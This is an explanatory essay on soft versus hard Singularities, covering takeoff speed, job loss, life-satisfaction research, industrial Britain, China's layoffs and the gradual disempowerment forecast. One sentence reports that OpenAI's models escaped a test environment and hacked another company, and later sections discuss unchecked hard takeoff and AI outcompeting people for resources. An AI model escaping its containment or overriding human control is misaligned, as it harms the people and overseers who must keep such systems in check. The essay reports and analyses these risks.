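# Soft and Hard Singularity: How the Speed of the AI Transition Affects Work and Wellbeing

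## What a soft and a hard Singularity are

A Singularity is a period in which superhuman AI changes the world so fast or so deeply that past experience is a poor guide to what comes next. In a soft Singularity, the change is gradual and makes no one less happy. In a hard Singularity, the change is abrupt and harms many people.

Neither phrase has a canonical source, and writers have used both loosely for about a decade. For example, Newsweek used "soft singularity" in the web address of a 2016 article about the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected AI to eliminate or rework whole industries but still thought the result would be a net positive. His view is weaker than the definition of a soft Singularity given here, because many people can lose even when there is a net gain. The definitions also tie speed to harm, although slow changes can hurt people too and fast ones don't always.

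For example, a 45-year-old claims handler at an insurance company reads accident reports and decides what to pay. On the soft path, software drafts her letters for the first few years, and she gets through more claims. The insurer stops replacing people who retire but keeps everyone else. In year five, after paid training, she starts visiting customers whose houses have flooded. By year ten machines can do most of that work too, and she works two days a week with an income as large as her old one. If she rated her satisfaction with her life every year, AI would never have lowered her rating.

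On the hard path, little happens for two years. In the third year the insurer buys a system that settles claims from start to finish and closes her department within months. Its competitors do the same, and so do banks and accounting firms, so several hundred thousand people with similar skills start looking for work at once. The training courses are full. She goes two years without a job, sells her house, and then takes part-time warehouse work at half her old pay until robots take over that work too. By year ten the country may be far richer and may have voted her a decent income, but she has had seven bad years.

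### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. Recalling it in 1958, Ulam wrote that ever faster progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. In mathematics a singularity is a point where some regular behavior breaks down. In physics the standard example is the center of a black hole.

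I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

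The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought these two strands together in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the term popular. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches. He based his main argument on evolution. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

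Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher level jobs among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity, and said it would leave truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". On his account, large-scale job loss comes before superhuman AI and is a warning of it.

The most widely read account of the Singularity is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a passage in which he describes a future period, not a moment, when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, "from our business models to the cycle of human life". Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology as this happened. Vinge had allowed that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye". The two men described roughly the same outcome but differed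 over how long it would take to arrive and whether humans would keep up.

There were so many versions of the Singularity that some critics doubted the term meant anything coherent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) reviewed the literature and concluded that all the careful accounts share three features. The first is acceleration, meaning that some quantity such as computing power per dollar, economic output or intelligence itself grows at an increasing rate. The second is discontinuity, a turning point past which people can't foresee events, much as an outside observer can't see past the event horizon of a black hole. The third is superintelligence, meaning minds so capable that human measures such as IQ scores are no longer informative.

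People who argue about soft and hard Singularities disagree most about discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to treat the arrival of superintelligence as a bigger break than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. Similarly, a believer in a soft Singularity expects the machines to arrive and growth to speed up, but doesn't expect any single year in a person's life to feel like an abrupt break.

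### Soft and hard takeoff

AI researchers also use "soft" and "hard" in an older pair of terms, "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Gopal Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls it hard if it takes minutes, hours or days and soft if it takes many months or years. The boundary is fuzzy. An older LessWrong wiki page, *AI takeoff*, counts a passage of months as hard, and the current version, *AI Takeoff*, allows a soft one to take decades.

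The distinction matters to safety researchers because a soft takeoff may give people time to notice and repair flaws in the first systems. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, found many reasons to be hopeful about a transition that took years, though people might debate when it began and ended. He was not very optimistic about one that took less than 100 hours, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He said it would have no obvious precursors and would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning.

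Sarma disagrees, arguing that the image of an explosion leads people to confuse takeoff speed, the rate at which the AI's intelligence rises, with the rate at which the world visibly changes. A more intelligent system would act with more information and skill, so if its designers had given it the right values, a hard takeoff would disrupt human life less than a soft one, in which half-competent systems would be at work for years. This conclusion depends entirely on the system having the right values, which nobody would have time to check in a takeoff lasting a few hours.

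His point about the two rates is sound even if one rejects the rest of his argument, and it explains why a hard takeoff differs from a hard Singularity. An AI could go from human-level to superhuman in a week inside a data center while insurers needed ten years to change how they handle claims. AI no better than a competent office worker could also replace office workers within two years without any takeoff.

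### Job loss and the economic singularity

An imaginary island can illustrate five terms for what happens to workers. It has 100 workers, each paid $60,000 a year, and a national income of $10 million. Wages total $6 million, so the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, is 60%. Then software takes over the work of the island's ten bookkeepers at a lower cost. The loss of those ten jobs is displacement. Six of the bookkeepers move to hotel jobs at $50,000, which is reallocation. Three keep looking and find nothing, which is unemployment. The tenth stops looking. Worklessness means having no paid work, whether or not one is looking for it, so it covers all four bookkeepers without jobs. If national income is still $10 million, wages now total $5.7 million and the labor share has fallen to 57%.

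Workers who lose their jobs to automation don't necessarily stay unemployed. The blog Cold Takes considers a case in which automation eliminates the jobs of more than three million Americans and argues that they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have for centuries. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to outperform them "at essentially every economically valuable task". The blog sets aside temporary displacement as no different from everyday job losses and openings. That is reasonable when jobs are lost at roughly the usual rate, but in a hard Singularity they would be lost faster.

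Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, calls the point at which reallocation stops working altogether the "economic singularity". In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) distinguished it from the technological singularity and expected it well before superintelligence. Chace (2025) defines it as the time when paid work has run out for all but a small minority of people. In his words, people would then be "not only unemployed, but unemployable". He considers 2040 a very reasonable possibility, with superintelligence following a few years later.

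Economists usually answer that automation makes production cheaper, which raises demand and creates new jobs. Chace agrees that this has happened in the past, except for horses. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today. He objects that nothing requires the new jobs to go to humans. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, so people moved into work that relies on thinking, which current machines replace.

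Chace expects mass unemployment to arrive suddenly, rather than profession by profession as most people imagine. As long as humans can do some paid work that machines can't, he argues, growing demand will draw nearly everyone into it, and employment will stay high even though people have to change jobs more and more often. When machines can do the last of that work too, full employment will quickly turn into full unemployment. If he is right, a steady rise in AI capability could end in an abrupt collapse of employment, with little sign of it in the employment figures until just before it happens. But this argument holds only if the shrinking set of human-only jobs can absorb nearly the whole workforce at wages people can live on. If wages fall as workers crowd into those jobs, people who still have work would fall into poverty years before the collapse.

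Chace thinks a world without jobs could be very good if governments prepare for it, but could bring mass starvation and panic if it came suddenly and without a plan. An economic singularity can therefore be part of either a soft or a hard Singularity, depending on how it comes about and what people live on afterwards.

### The gentle Singularity and its critics

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known recent case for a soft Singularity in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on his blog on June 10, 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

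Altman's main reason is that people adapt. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a novel. As he puts it, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Exponential growth looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but it is one smooth curve. Altman grants that whole classes of jobs will go away, but he expects the world to get richer so quickly that societies should be able to consider policies that were never realistic before and build a new social contract piece by piece over decades. He also expects new jobs to appear, as they did after the industrial revolution. Many of the jobs people do today would seem fake to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago. He adds that people have a lasting advantage over machines because they are hard-wired to care about other people and not much about machines.

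Parts of the essay conflict with its title. Altman also describes AI that might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, and robots that run the supply chains for building more robots. If those feedback loops work as he describes, workers would have much less time to adapt than they had in the industrial revolution, his own precedent, when job change stretched over generations.

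In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, an almost line-by-line response to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the precedent. He argues that people in the past built tools and used them to do more things, but superintelligent AI would be more than a tool. It would also be better at whatever new things people thought of doing, so "an AI does the new job too". He expects a repeat of what happened in chess, where a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for a short time, until the human stopped adding anything. He adds that people cannot adapt to losing the resources they need to survive.

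Mowshowitz makes an exception for activities that don't count unless a human does them, which is close to Altman's point about caring for other people. They differ over how much such work there will be. Chess fits both views because people still want to watch humans play, long after computers overtook them, but very few players make a living at it.

Altman's plan is to first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz also objects that the essay doesn't explain how to achieve the first step or who would set the limits in the second. He expects a very rich world to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but points out that nothing would force its elite to do so.

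Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and summed up its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary catches the tone but isn't quite fair, since the essay also predicts the end of whole classes of jobs. Altman has grown more confident since. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he told a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be hugely positive for the world. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

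Altman's forecast may not describe a soft Singularity in the strict sense, even if all of it comes true. He expects gradual change that leaves the world much better off, with some "very hard parts". Those parts could mean years of lower income and lost status for people whose kind of job disappears. Under the strict definition, a lasting gain for everyone else does not make up for a drop in these people's happiness.

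## What it means for no one's happiness to drop

In a soft Singularity, no one's happiness drops because of AI. Whether a future meets that definition depends on whose happiness counts, how it is measured, over what period, and against what baseline. No society meets the strictest version of this standard, even in uneventful years, while almost any rich future would meet the loosest.

### Whose happiness

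Suppose 100 people all rate their life satisfaction at 7.0 out of 10. After AI arrives, 90 of them rise to 7.5 and the other 10 fall to 5.5. The average has risen to 7.3, but one person in ten has lost 1.5 points.

The definition of a soft Singularity requires more than a higher average. It follows a stricter rule that economists call the Pareto principle. In the version that matters here, a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This change raises the average but fails the test because it leaves ten people worse off, and even one would be enough to fail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that most public policies hurt some people while helping others, so the principle can't be used to judge them.

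In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed more permissive tests. Kaldor's test approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards. Hicks's test approves it if the losers could not have paid the winners beforehand to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the Pareto principle already approves the change. If they don't, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the mere possibility "a meager consolation" to the losers, and adds that such tests favor the rich because they can offer large sums for what they want. The owners of AI companies would probably be among the biggest winners from a transition to AI, and could in theory afford a great deal of compensation. A Kaldor-Hicks standard would therefore approve most futures in which AI made a country much richer, including many hard ones.

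John Harsanyi, another economist, made a better argument for the average. He held that an impartial judge should choose for society as if she had an equal chance of becoming anyone in it. Before AI arrives, each of the 100 people would have a 90% chance of gaining 0.5 points and a 10% chance of losing 1.5, for an expected gain of 0.3. Many people would take that bet, though a very cautious person would look mainly at the worst outcome and refuse. But real workers don't face equal odds. A claims handler has more reason to worry about the next few years than a plumber. Even if the odds were equal and everyone had accepted them, ten people would still end up at 5.5. That wouldn't meet the definition, which concerns what happens to people rather than their odds beforehand.

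### Life satisfaction, mood and purpose

The OECD's measurement guidelines (2025) divide people's reports of their own well-being into three parts. Life evaluation is a considered judgment of one's life, such as life satisfaction. Affect means feelings and moods. Eudaimonia means a sense of worth, meaning and purpose. The three can change independently, and money affects them differently.

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson considers the implications of AI outperforming people at intellectual work in general. She finds that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases bring roughly equal gains. In an example from *The New Stylized Facts about Income and Subjective Well-Being* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2012), going from $1,000 to $2,000 raises satisfaction as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000.

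Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, estimated the size of the effect from Gallup surveys in up to 155 countries. They fitted the line

W = a + b × ln(GDP per person),

where W is a country's average well-being in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread within a country. The slope b came to 0.33 when the survey asked people to place their lives on a ladder from worst to best possible, and 0.44 when it asked how satisfied they were. Doubling an income adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm, so a doubling goes with a gain of 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations. Deaton (2008), in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, used the plain scale from 0 to 10 and found a slope of 0.838 across 123 countries. On that figure, a doubling goes with about 0.58 points.

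Stevenson and Wolfers found no support for the claim, made by many scholars, that extra income stops mattering once a country has met its people's basic needs. They tested several of the proposed thresholds, which ranged from $8,000 to $25,000 per person. In the Gallup data, the same percentage rise in income went with a larger rise in satisfaction among countries above $15,000 than among those below. If the relationship continued far beyond today's incomes, a tenfold rise in income would add about 1.9 points of satisfaction. No country has been that rich, though, and Stevenson cautions that satisfaction may still level off at some point.

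The same slope gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to compensate the ten losers fully. Suppose all 100 people started with $60,000 a year and the state fully replaces the losers' wages. Their loss of 1.5 points then comes from everything else they lost with their jobs. To make up for that with money alone, each would need about six times as much, or $360,000 a year. If the ninety winners' gain of 0.5 points comes entirely from higher pay, they now earn about $109,000 each. They could fund the compensation by giving up $33,000 each, about two thirds of their raise. The losers would then be back at 7.0 and the winners at about 7.2. The average would be slightly lower than without the compensation, so a country that wants the highest average has a reason not to compensate the losers.

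This calculation assumes the slope is causal, which is generous. Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, notes that a correlation between countries doesn't show that income produces the difference. She also points to American women, whose life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. Deaton found that among countries with the same income, life satisfaction was lower where the economy had recently grown faster. He called this one of the most surprising results in his paper, and it conflicts with most earlier research, so it is a weak basis for predictions about AI. But it is some evidence against assuming that people feel the benefit of growth immediately.

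Growth can also fail to reach most people. According to Sacks and colleagues, GDP per person in the United States roughly doubled after 1972, while Americans' reported well-being fell slightly. The log of average income rose by 0.8, but the average of each person's log income, which is the measure that should matter for well-being, rose by only 0.17 among the people surveyed. With a slope of 0.34 standard deviations of well-being per unit of log income, the first increase implies a gain of 0.27 standard deviations and the second a gain of 0.06. Other social changes could easily offset the smaller gain.

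Daily mood also improves with income, but the evidence took longer to settle. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Deaton reported that mood stopped improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. A later joint reanalysis, *Income and emotional well-being*, found that this was true only of the least happy 20% of people. The people a transition hurts most could well be in that group, so compensation may not fully restore their mood.

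Purpose doesn't rise with income in the same way. When Gallup surveyed people in 132 countries, those in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Stevenson reports that the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener attribute this to poor countries being more religious. Once one accounts for religiosity, the negative relationship between income and meaning disappears, so income itself doesn't seem to reduce purpose or reliably increase it. Average income also has little to do with whether people felt proud of something they did the day before, or did something interesting.

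Data from within Japan give slightly more support to the idea that money helps. In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people how strongly they feel *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living. Richer people reported more of it, but the link was much weaker than for life satisfaction, and volunteering and community activities mattered more. Marinescu expects governments to find it easier to replace the income from a job than the happiness and meaning it provides.

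A former claims handler on a generous public income might therefore rate her life at 7.5, up from 7.0, and still feel less useful than before. Her happiness hasn't dropped on the definition used here, which is based on life satisfaction. This measure lets her weigh money, mood and purpose as she sees fit, and surveys have asked the same people about it for decades. But Deaton found that national life satisfaction hardly responds to life expectancy or to how many people have HIV, and concluded that it can't stand in for well-being as a whole. If AI caused a widespread loss of purpose, that would be a serious harm even if life satisfaction didn't fall.

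Small changes in a survey's wording can also look like changes in happiness. In 1964 a Japanese survey replaced its top answer, a milder statement of general satisfaction, with "Completely satisfied". The share of people choosing the top answer fell from 18.3% to 4.4%. Anyone who tracks happiness through a transition has to keep the wording the same.

### Over what period

Under the strictest reading, AI must never lower anyone's rating, even for a year. Under a looser one, only the total of a person's ratings over their whole life must not fall. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes a suitable unit for that total, the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

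For example, a translator loses his job to AI at 45. His rating falls from 7 to 5 for three years, so he loses 6 WELLBYs. AI then makes his country rich, and he lives at 7.5 until he dies at 85. He gains 18.5 WELLBYs over those 37 years, making up his loss by age 60 and ending with a net gain of 12.5. His colleague loses her job at 62, has the same three bad years and the same recovery, and dies at 70. She gains only 2.5 WELLBYs in her five good years, which leaves her with a net loss of 3.5, and someone who dies during the bad years recovers nothing.

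Under whole-life accounting, then, the same job loss is acceptable for the young and harmful for the old. An entire generation can also lose out by this measure. Stevenson notes that the typical person born as Britain began to industrialize finished working before the new technology brought people like them any gains. Their grandchildren's prosperity could not raise their own ratings. The translator at least receives the later gain himself, but it can't help him at 46, when he needs it, and he can't know that it will come.

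Adaptation makes these calculations less certain. According to set-point theory, each person has a baseline of life satisfaction, set largely by temperament, and returns to it after good or bad events, a process psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. If people always adapted fully, no transition and no amount of wealth could change their happiness for long.

People may adapt more fully to gains than to losses. Deaton cites a German study in which life satisfaction adapted completely to higher income within four years. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, which followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years, found that people who lost work did not, on average, fully return to their earlier level of satisfaction, even once they had new jobs. If the translator's gain of half a point faded within four years, it would bring him at most 2 WELLBYs, compared with the 6 he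 lost. That may be too pessimistic. People in rich countries remain more satisfied than people in poor ones, which would be odd if everyone got used to higher incomes so quickly. A lasting rise in living standards may improve satisfaction more than an individual raise does. Still, it would be unwise to justify three bad years by promising that the next forty will be better.

### Compared with what

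Taken literally, the condition that nobody's rating falls would fail even without AI. Fujita and Diener's *Life Satisfaction Set Point* followed 3,608 Germans who rated their lives every year from 1984 to 2000. Ratings changed by an average of 1.5 points from one year to the next, partly because of recent events and partly because of measurement error. To filter out short-lived swings, the study compared each person's average over the first five years with their average over the last five. The average fell significantly for 18% of people and rose significantly for 6%. Chance alone would have produced a significant change in about 5%. People whose averages changed significantly moved by 2.2 points on average.

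If the 100 people in the example resembled these Germans, about 18 of them would have become lastingly less satisfied over a similar period anyway. The ten people whom AI harmed could easily go unnoticed among them. Each of those ten also lost only 1.5 points, which is no more than the average year-to-year change in one person's rating.

The sensible alternative is to count only the losses that the transition causes. If the claims handler's rating falls from 7 to 6 because software has taken her job, the drop counts, but it doesn't if the cause is her husband's death. This means comparing her life with the one she would have had without AI, which nobody can observe.

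Applied strictly, this comparison also counts missed gains as losses. A young lawyer whose happiness rating stays at 7.0, but would have reached 7.5 in a world without AI, is worse off because of AI even though her happiness hasn't dropped. Counting such cases would make the standard much harder to meet, since nearly everyone could have had a better career in some other world. The word "drop" is a reason to leave them out, so that a loss counts only if AI causes a person's happiness to fall below its earlier level.

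Researchers can estimate such losses for groups. Suppose that half the insurers in a country adopt a system that settles claims and the other half don't. If the average happiness rating of claims handlers falls from 7.0 to 6.4 at the first group of companies and from 7.0 to 6.8 at the second, the system probably lowered the first group's average by about 0.4 points. With a thousand people in each group, most of the random movement in individual ratings cancels out. But researchers can't tell which of the thousand are unhappy because of AI, since some may have been miserable for other reasons and others may be glad to have left.

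This method compares people affected by AI with similar people who aren't yet affected, so how well it works depends on the speed of the transition. If every insurer adopts the system within months, as on the hard path, no comparison group remains. Even workers who keep their jobs may worry about losing them, and falling prices or rising taxes affect everyone. A slow transition preserves comparison groups for longer, but over twenty years wars, recessions and new governments also change how people rate their lives. In either case the method will miss some harm, so finding no measurable loss doesn't prove that no one's happiness dropped.

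### The weakest standard that is still soft

The strict definition remains the ideal, but nobody could confirm that a society had met it. For a standard to be usable, surveys must be able to show that a society has failed it, and it must not permit the claims handler's seven bad years. The weakest standard that seems to meet both requirements applies to groups of people whom AI affects in the same way, such as everyone in one occupation who loses a job to it in a given year. Over the five years after AI first affects them, the group's average life satisfaction must not fall further below its earlier level than it would have without AI.

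Five years is long enough to smooth out ordinary swings and short enough that most people will live through it. For those who die sooner, only the years they lived count. A person who drops two points for six months and then rises to half a point above the old level averages 0.25 points above it over five years, which is acceptable. The translator's three bad years leave his five-year average a full point below his old level, and forty good years afterwards don't change that. Compensation counts only if it improves people's ratings within the five years.

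The result depends mostly on the size of the groups. If the group is the whole population, only the overall average counts, and the 100 people pass with their 7.3. If the ten who lost their jobs are counted as a separate group, they fail by 1.5 points. Even in a small group, a colleague who ends up happier can offset one who ends up less happy. A society that meets this standard may therefore still include people whom AI has made unhappy, but they would be scattered cases, and no occupation, age group or town would have become less happy on average.

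## Whether a gradual transition is harmless and an abrupt one harmful

A gradual transition can be harmful and an abrupt one fairly harmless, although a soft Singularity is defined as both gradual and harmless, and a hard one as both abrupt and harmful. Suppose an insurer closes its claims department over fifteen years, cutting pay a little each year and training nobody for other work. No single change would be abrupt, yet a claims handler there would be worse off for most of her career. If the insurer instead closed the department overnight and paid everyone a full salary until retirement, she might miss her colleagues, but she would keep her house and avoid most of the hardship of losing her job.

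Real or proposed cases exist for all four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Britain after about 1840; urban China in the 1980s | Britain from 1780 to 1840; a slow loss of human influence to AI (forecast) |
| **Abrupt** | A hard takeoff by well-designed AI (proposed) | Russia after 1991; East Germany after 1990, with smaller and mostly temporary harm |

The historical cases in the harmless column are only the nearest fits, since there are no good surveys of life satisfaction for either.

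### Why gradual change might be harmless

The argument that gradual change harms nobody needs three premises:

1. People can adapt to a new economy if they have enough time.
2. Governments, schools and employers use that time to help them.
3. The gains reach the people who lose out while they are losing, and not a generation later.

Altman's forecast of a gentle Singularity relies on workers adapting, governments helping, and the gains arriving in time. If all three happen, a worker whose job is slowly disappearing can retrain before it is gone, someone else pays for the course, and her income never falls. But only the first depends mainly on speed. Whether governments help and whether the gains arrive in time also depend on who holds power and who owns the new machines.

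### Early industrial Britain

The industrial revolution was gradual, but wages still lagged behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Real wages didn't rise at all between 1800 and 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, just as wages were starting to catch up.

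Allen explains the delay with a model in which output depends on three inputs:

Y = f(AL, K, T),

where Y is national output, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital such as factories and machines, T the amount of land, and A a measure of how far technology multiplies each worker's labor. If A doubles, the country has in effect twice as much labor but no more factories. Capital is then scarce, so its owners can earn more from it. In Allen's figures the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th. Standard growth models assume that people save a fixed share of all income. Allen assumes instead that savings come from the income of property owners, so higher profits paid for more investment. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

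If this is right, the delay was part of how growth worked. High profits paid for the factories that later raised wages, and workers had to wait until enough had been built. Giving people more time to adapt would not have shortened the wait.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes part of this. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer estimates of national output and finds a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real earnings by about 12%. The gap then widened, but it was small again by 1850. Crafts also distinguishes what a wage is worth to the worker from what it costs the employer. As cotton cloth got cheaper, British factories had to sell more of it to pay the same wage, while workers still had to spend most of that wage on other things. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages roughly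 kept up with output.

This changes who appears to have gained. Allen estimates that the labor share fell from about 60% of national income in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th. In Crafts's figures, it rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and the share of profits grew at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of technology sharply reducing the labor share "must look elsewhere".

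The dispute matters less for the workers themselves than it seems, because their living standards depended on what their wages could buy. Crafts keeps Allen's series for real wages, which rose very slowly. Some other estimates show much larger gains, of 35% or 47% between 1780 and 1840, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. His better argument for optimism is that the population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the older economy could have supported without falling wages. He calculates that in the older economy the extra people would have pushed real wages down by about 25%. British workers in 1820 may therefore have been better off than they would have been without industrialization, and that comparison determines whether a loss counts as harm.

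Wages leave out much of what industrialization did to people. Stevenson notes that life expectancy and infant mortality in England and Wales barely improved until the 1870s, and that coal smoke and poor sanitation made the industrial cities especially deadly. An average wage that hardly moves for decades also hides losses, because if some trades did well, others must have become poorer.

Parliament did not make good use of the time either. It kept food prices high with the Corn Laws until 1846. So the British case is strong evidence against the premise that gains arrive while people are losing, and some evidence against the premise that governments use the time. It is weaker evidence that the average worker's happiness fell, because nobody surveyed workers about their happiness at the time.

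### China from 1990 to 2010

In China, output and consumption per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2009, perhaps the fastest two decades of growth any country has had. Given the usual relationship between income and life satisfaction across countries, average satisfaction should have risen by 0.6 to 1 point on a scale from 1 to 10. In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010*, Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues (2012) found that average satisfaction in surveys fell by 0.76 points between 1990 and 2001 and then only partly recovered.

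The losses fell mostly on the poor. In 1990, 65% of people in the bottom third of incomes and 68% of those in the top third rated their satisfaction at 7 or higher. By 2007, the share had fallen to 42% in the bottom third and risen to 71% in the top third. The gap between rich and poor in the share who called their health good or very good also widened, from 4 percentage points in 1990 to 28 in 2007.

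Incomes rose in every group, so poverty can't explain the drop in satisfaction. Easterlin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the loss of secure jobs and the benefits that came with them. In 1990 most urban workers had what the Chinese called an iron rice bowl, a job for life that included housing, health care, child care and a pension. To make state-owned enterprises more efficient, the government then put money into a few large, productive ones and let go of thousands of small ones that employed many people. According to Easterlin, Wang and Wang, in *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, 50 million of the 78 million workers in state enterprises lost their jobs in little more than a decade, and another 20 million lost jobs in urban collectives. Unemployment went from almost nothing to more than 10%. Workers who kept their jobs lost these guarantees too. The economy grew throughout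 this period, and was growing close to its fastest around 2005, when satisfaction was near its lowest.

The 12 years from 1990 to 2002 were enough time for a 25-year-old to prepare for a different economy, but usually not for a 40-year-old. Satisfaction fell most among people aged 30 to 44 in 1990. By 2002 fewer than 70% of them had work, and employers had pushed 21% into early retirement. People in their twenties in 1990 became only slightly less satisfied and later returned to roughly their original level. By 2002, 35% of them had a college education, compared with 11% to 15% of older people.

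The government eventually responded by sharply slowing the layoffs from 2004, and health and pension coverage began to improve. Unemployment fell and satisfaction rose, most of all among the poor. By 2012 average satisfaction had reached 6.85, still below its 1990 level of 7.29.

The figure for 1990 looks suspiciously high, because China ranked 18th in satisfaction but 33rd in income among the 35 countries with data. Easterlin and colleagues reply that people at every level of education and income scored above 7, and that the Soviet Union, whose labor policies China had copied, scored 7.26 before its own transition. Four separate survey series also show lower satisfaction in the early 2000s than before or after. The cause of the fall is less certain than the fall itself, because the longest series has only five surveys, and its correlation between satisfaction and unemployment narrowly misses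 even a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

Someone who believes gradual change is harmless could object, with some reason, that China's wasn't gradual. Specialists describe the years before the layoffs as an era of "reform without losers", which ended abruptly. But a transition can be gradual for a country and still be sudden for the people in it. China's reforms stretched over decades, while a worker at a small state factory lost her job, her clinic and her pension on the same day. For a transition to be soft, it has to be gradual for individuals too.

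### Gradual disempowerment

Higher incomes and secure jobs might not be enough either, because people could still lose control of their society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could cause this in small steps, without a sudden leap in ability or a plot by the machines.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason may be that these systems depend on people. Companies need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dependence also limits how bad things can get, because a state that can't keep its people alive eventually collapses. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

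AI would weaken this dependence step by step, and each change would make the others more likely. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to a rival that hands those decisions to faster and cheaper machines. As other companies follow, less of the national income goes to wages, and ordinary people have less influence over what companies produce. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so it loses less by ignoring workers. Companies that benefit can spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their own economic position.

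Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps through public payments or shares in AI companies, but have less and less say in where the economy is going. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

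A Singularity can look soft for many years and then turn out not to be, because relative disempowerment would not at first lower reported happiness. In year ten of the soft path, the claims handler works two days a week on an income as large as her old one, and her life satisfaction rating has never fallen. But if her income comes from a government that no longer needs her work, her taxes or her cooperation, it depends on that government's goodwill. A life satisfaction survey would show no decline until the payments shrank, and by then voters might be unable to restore them.

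The argument also counts against the premise that governments use the time. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a gradual transition gives governments decades to act but slowly removes their reasons for acting. It may also fail to alarm anyone, because no single year looks like a disaster.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) considers this forecast too mechanical. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he points out that all its feedback runs in one direction, with each loss of influence leading to the next, whereas real societies also push back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. It seems to him contrary to both history and sociology that millions of people would lose power without a serious fight.

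Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and it loses its force when machines can do their jobs. China's experience supports both sides. Its leaders didn't face competitive elections, yet they changed course when unemployment soared, which is the kind of correction Jedlička has in mind. But they still depended on those workers and had reason to fear them, so we don't know what they would have done with a workforce they didn't need.

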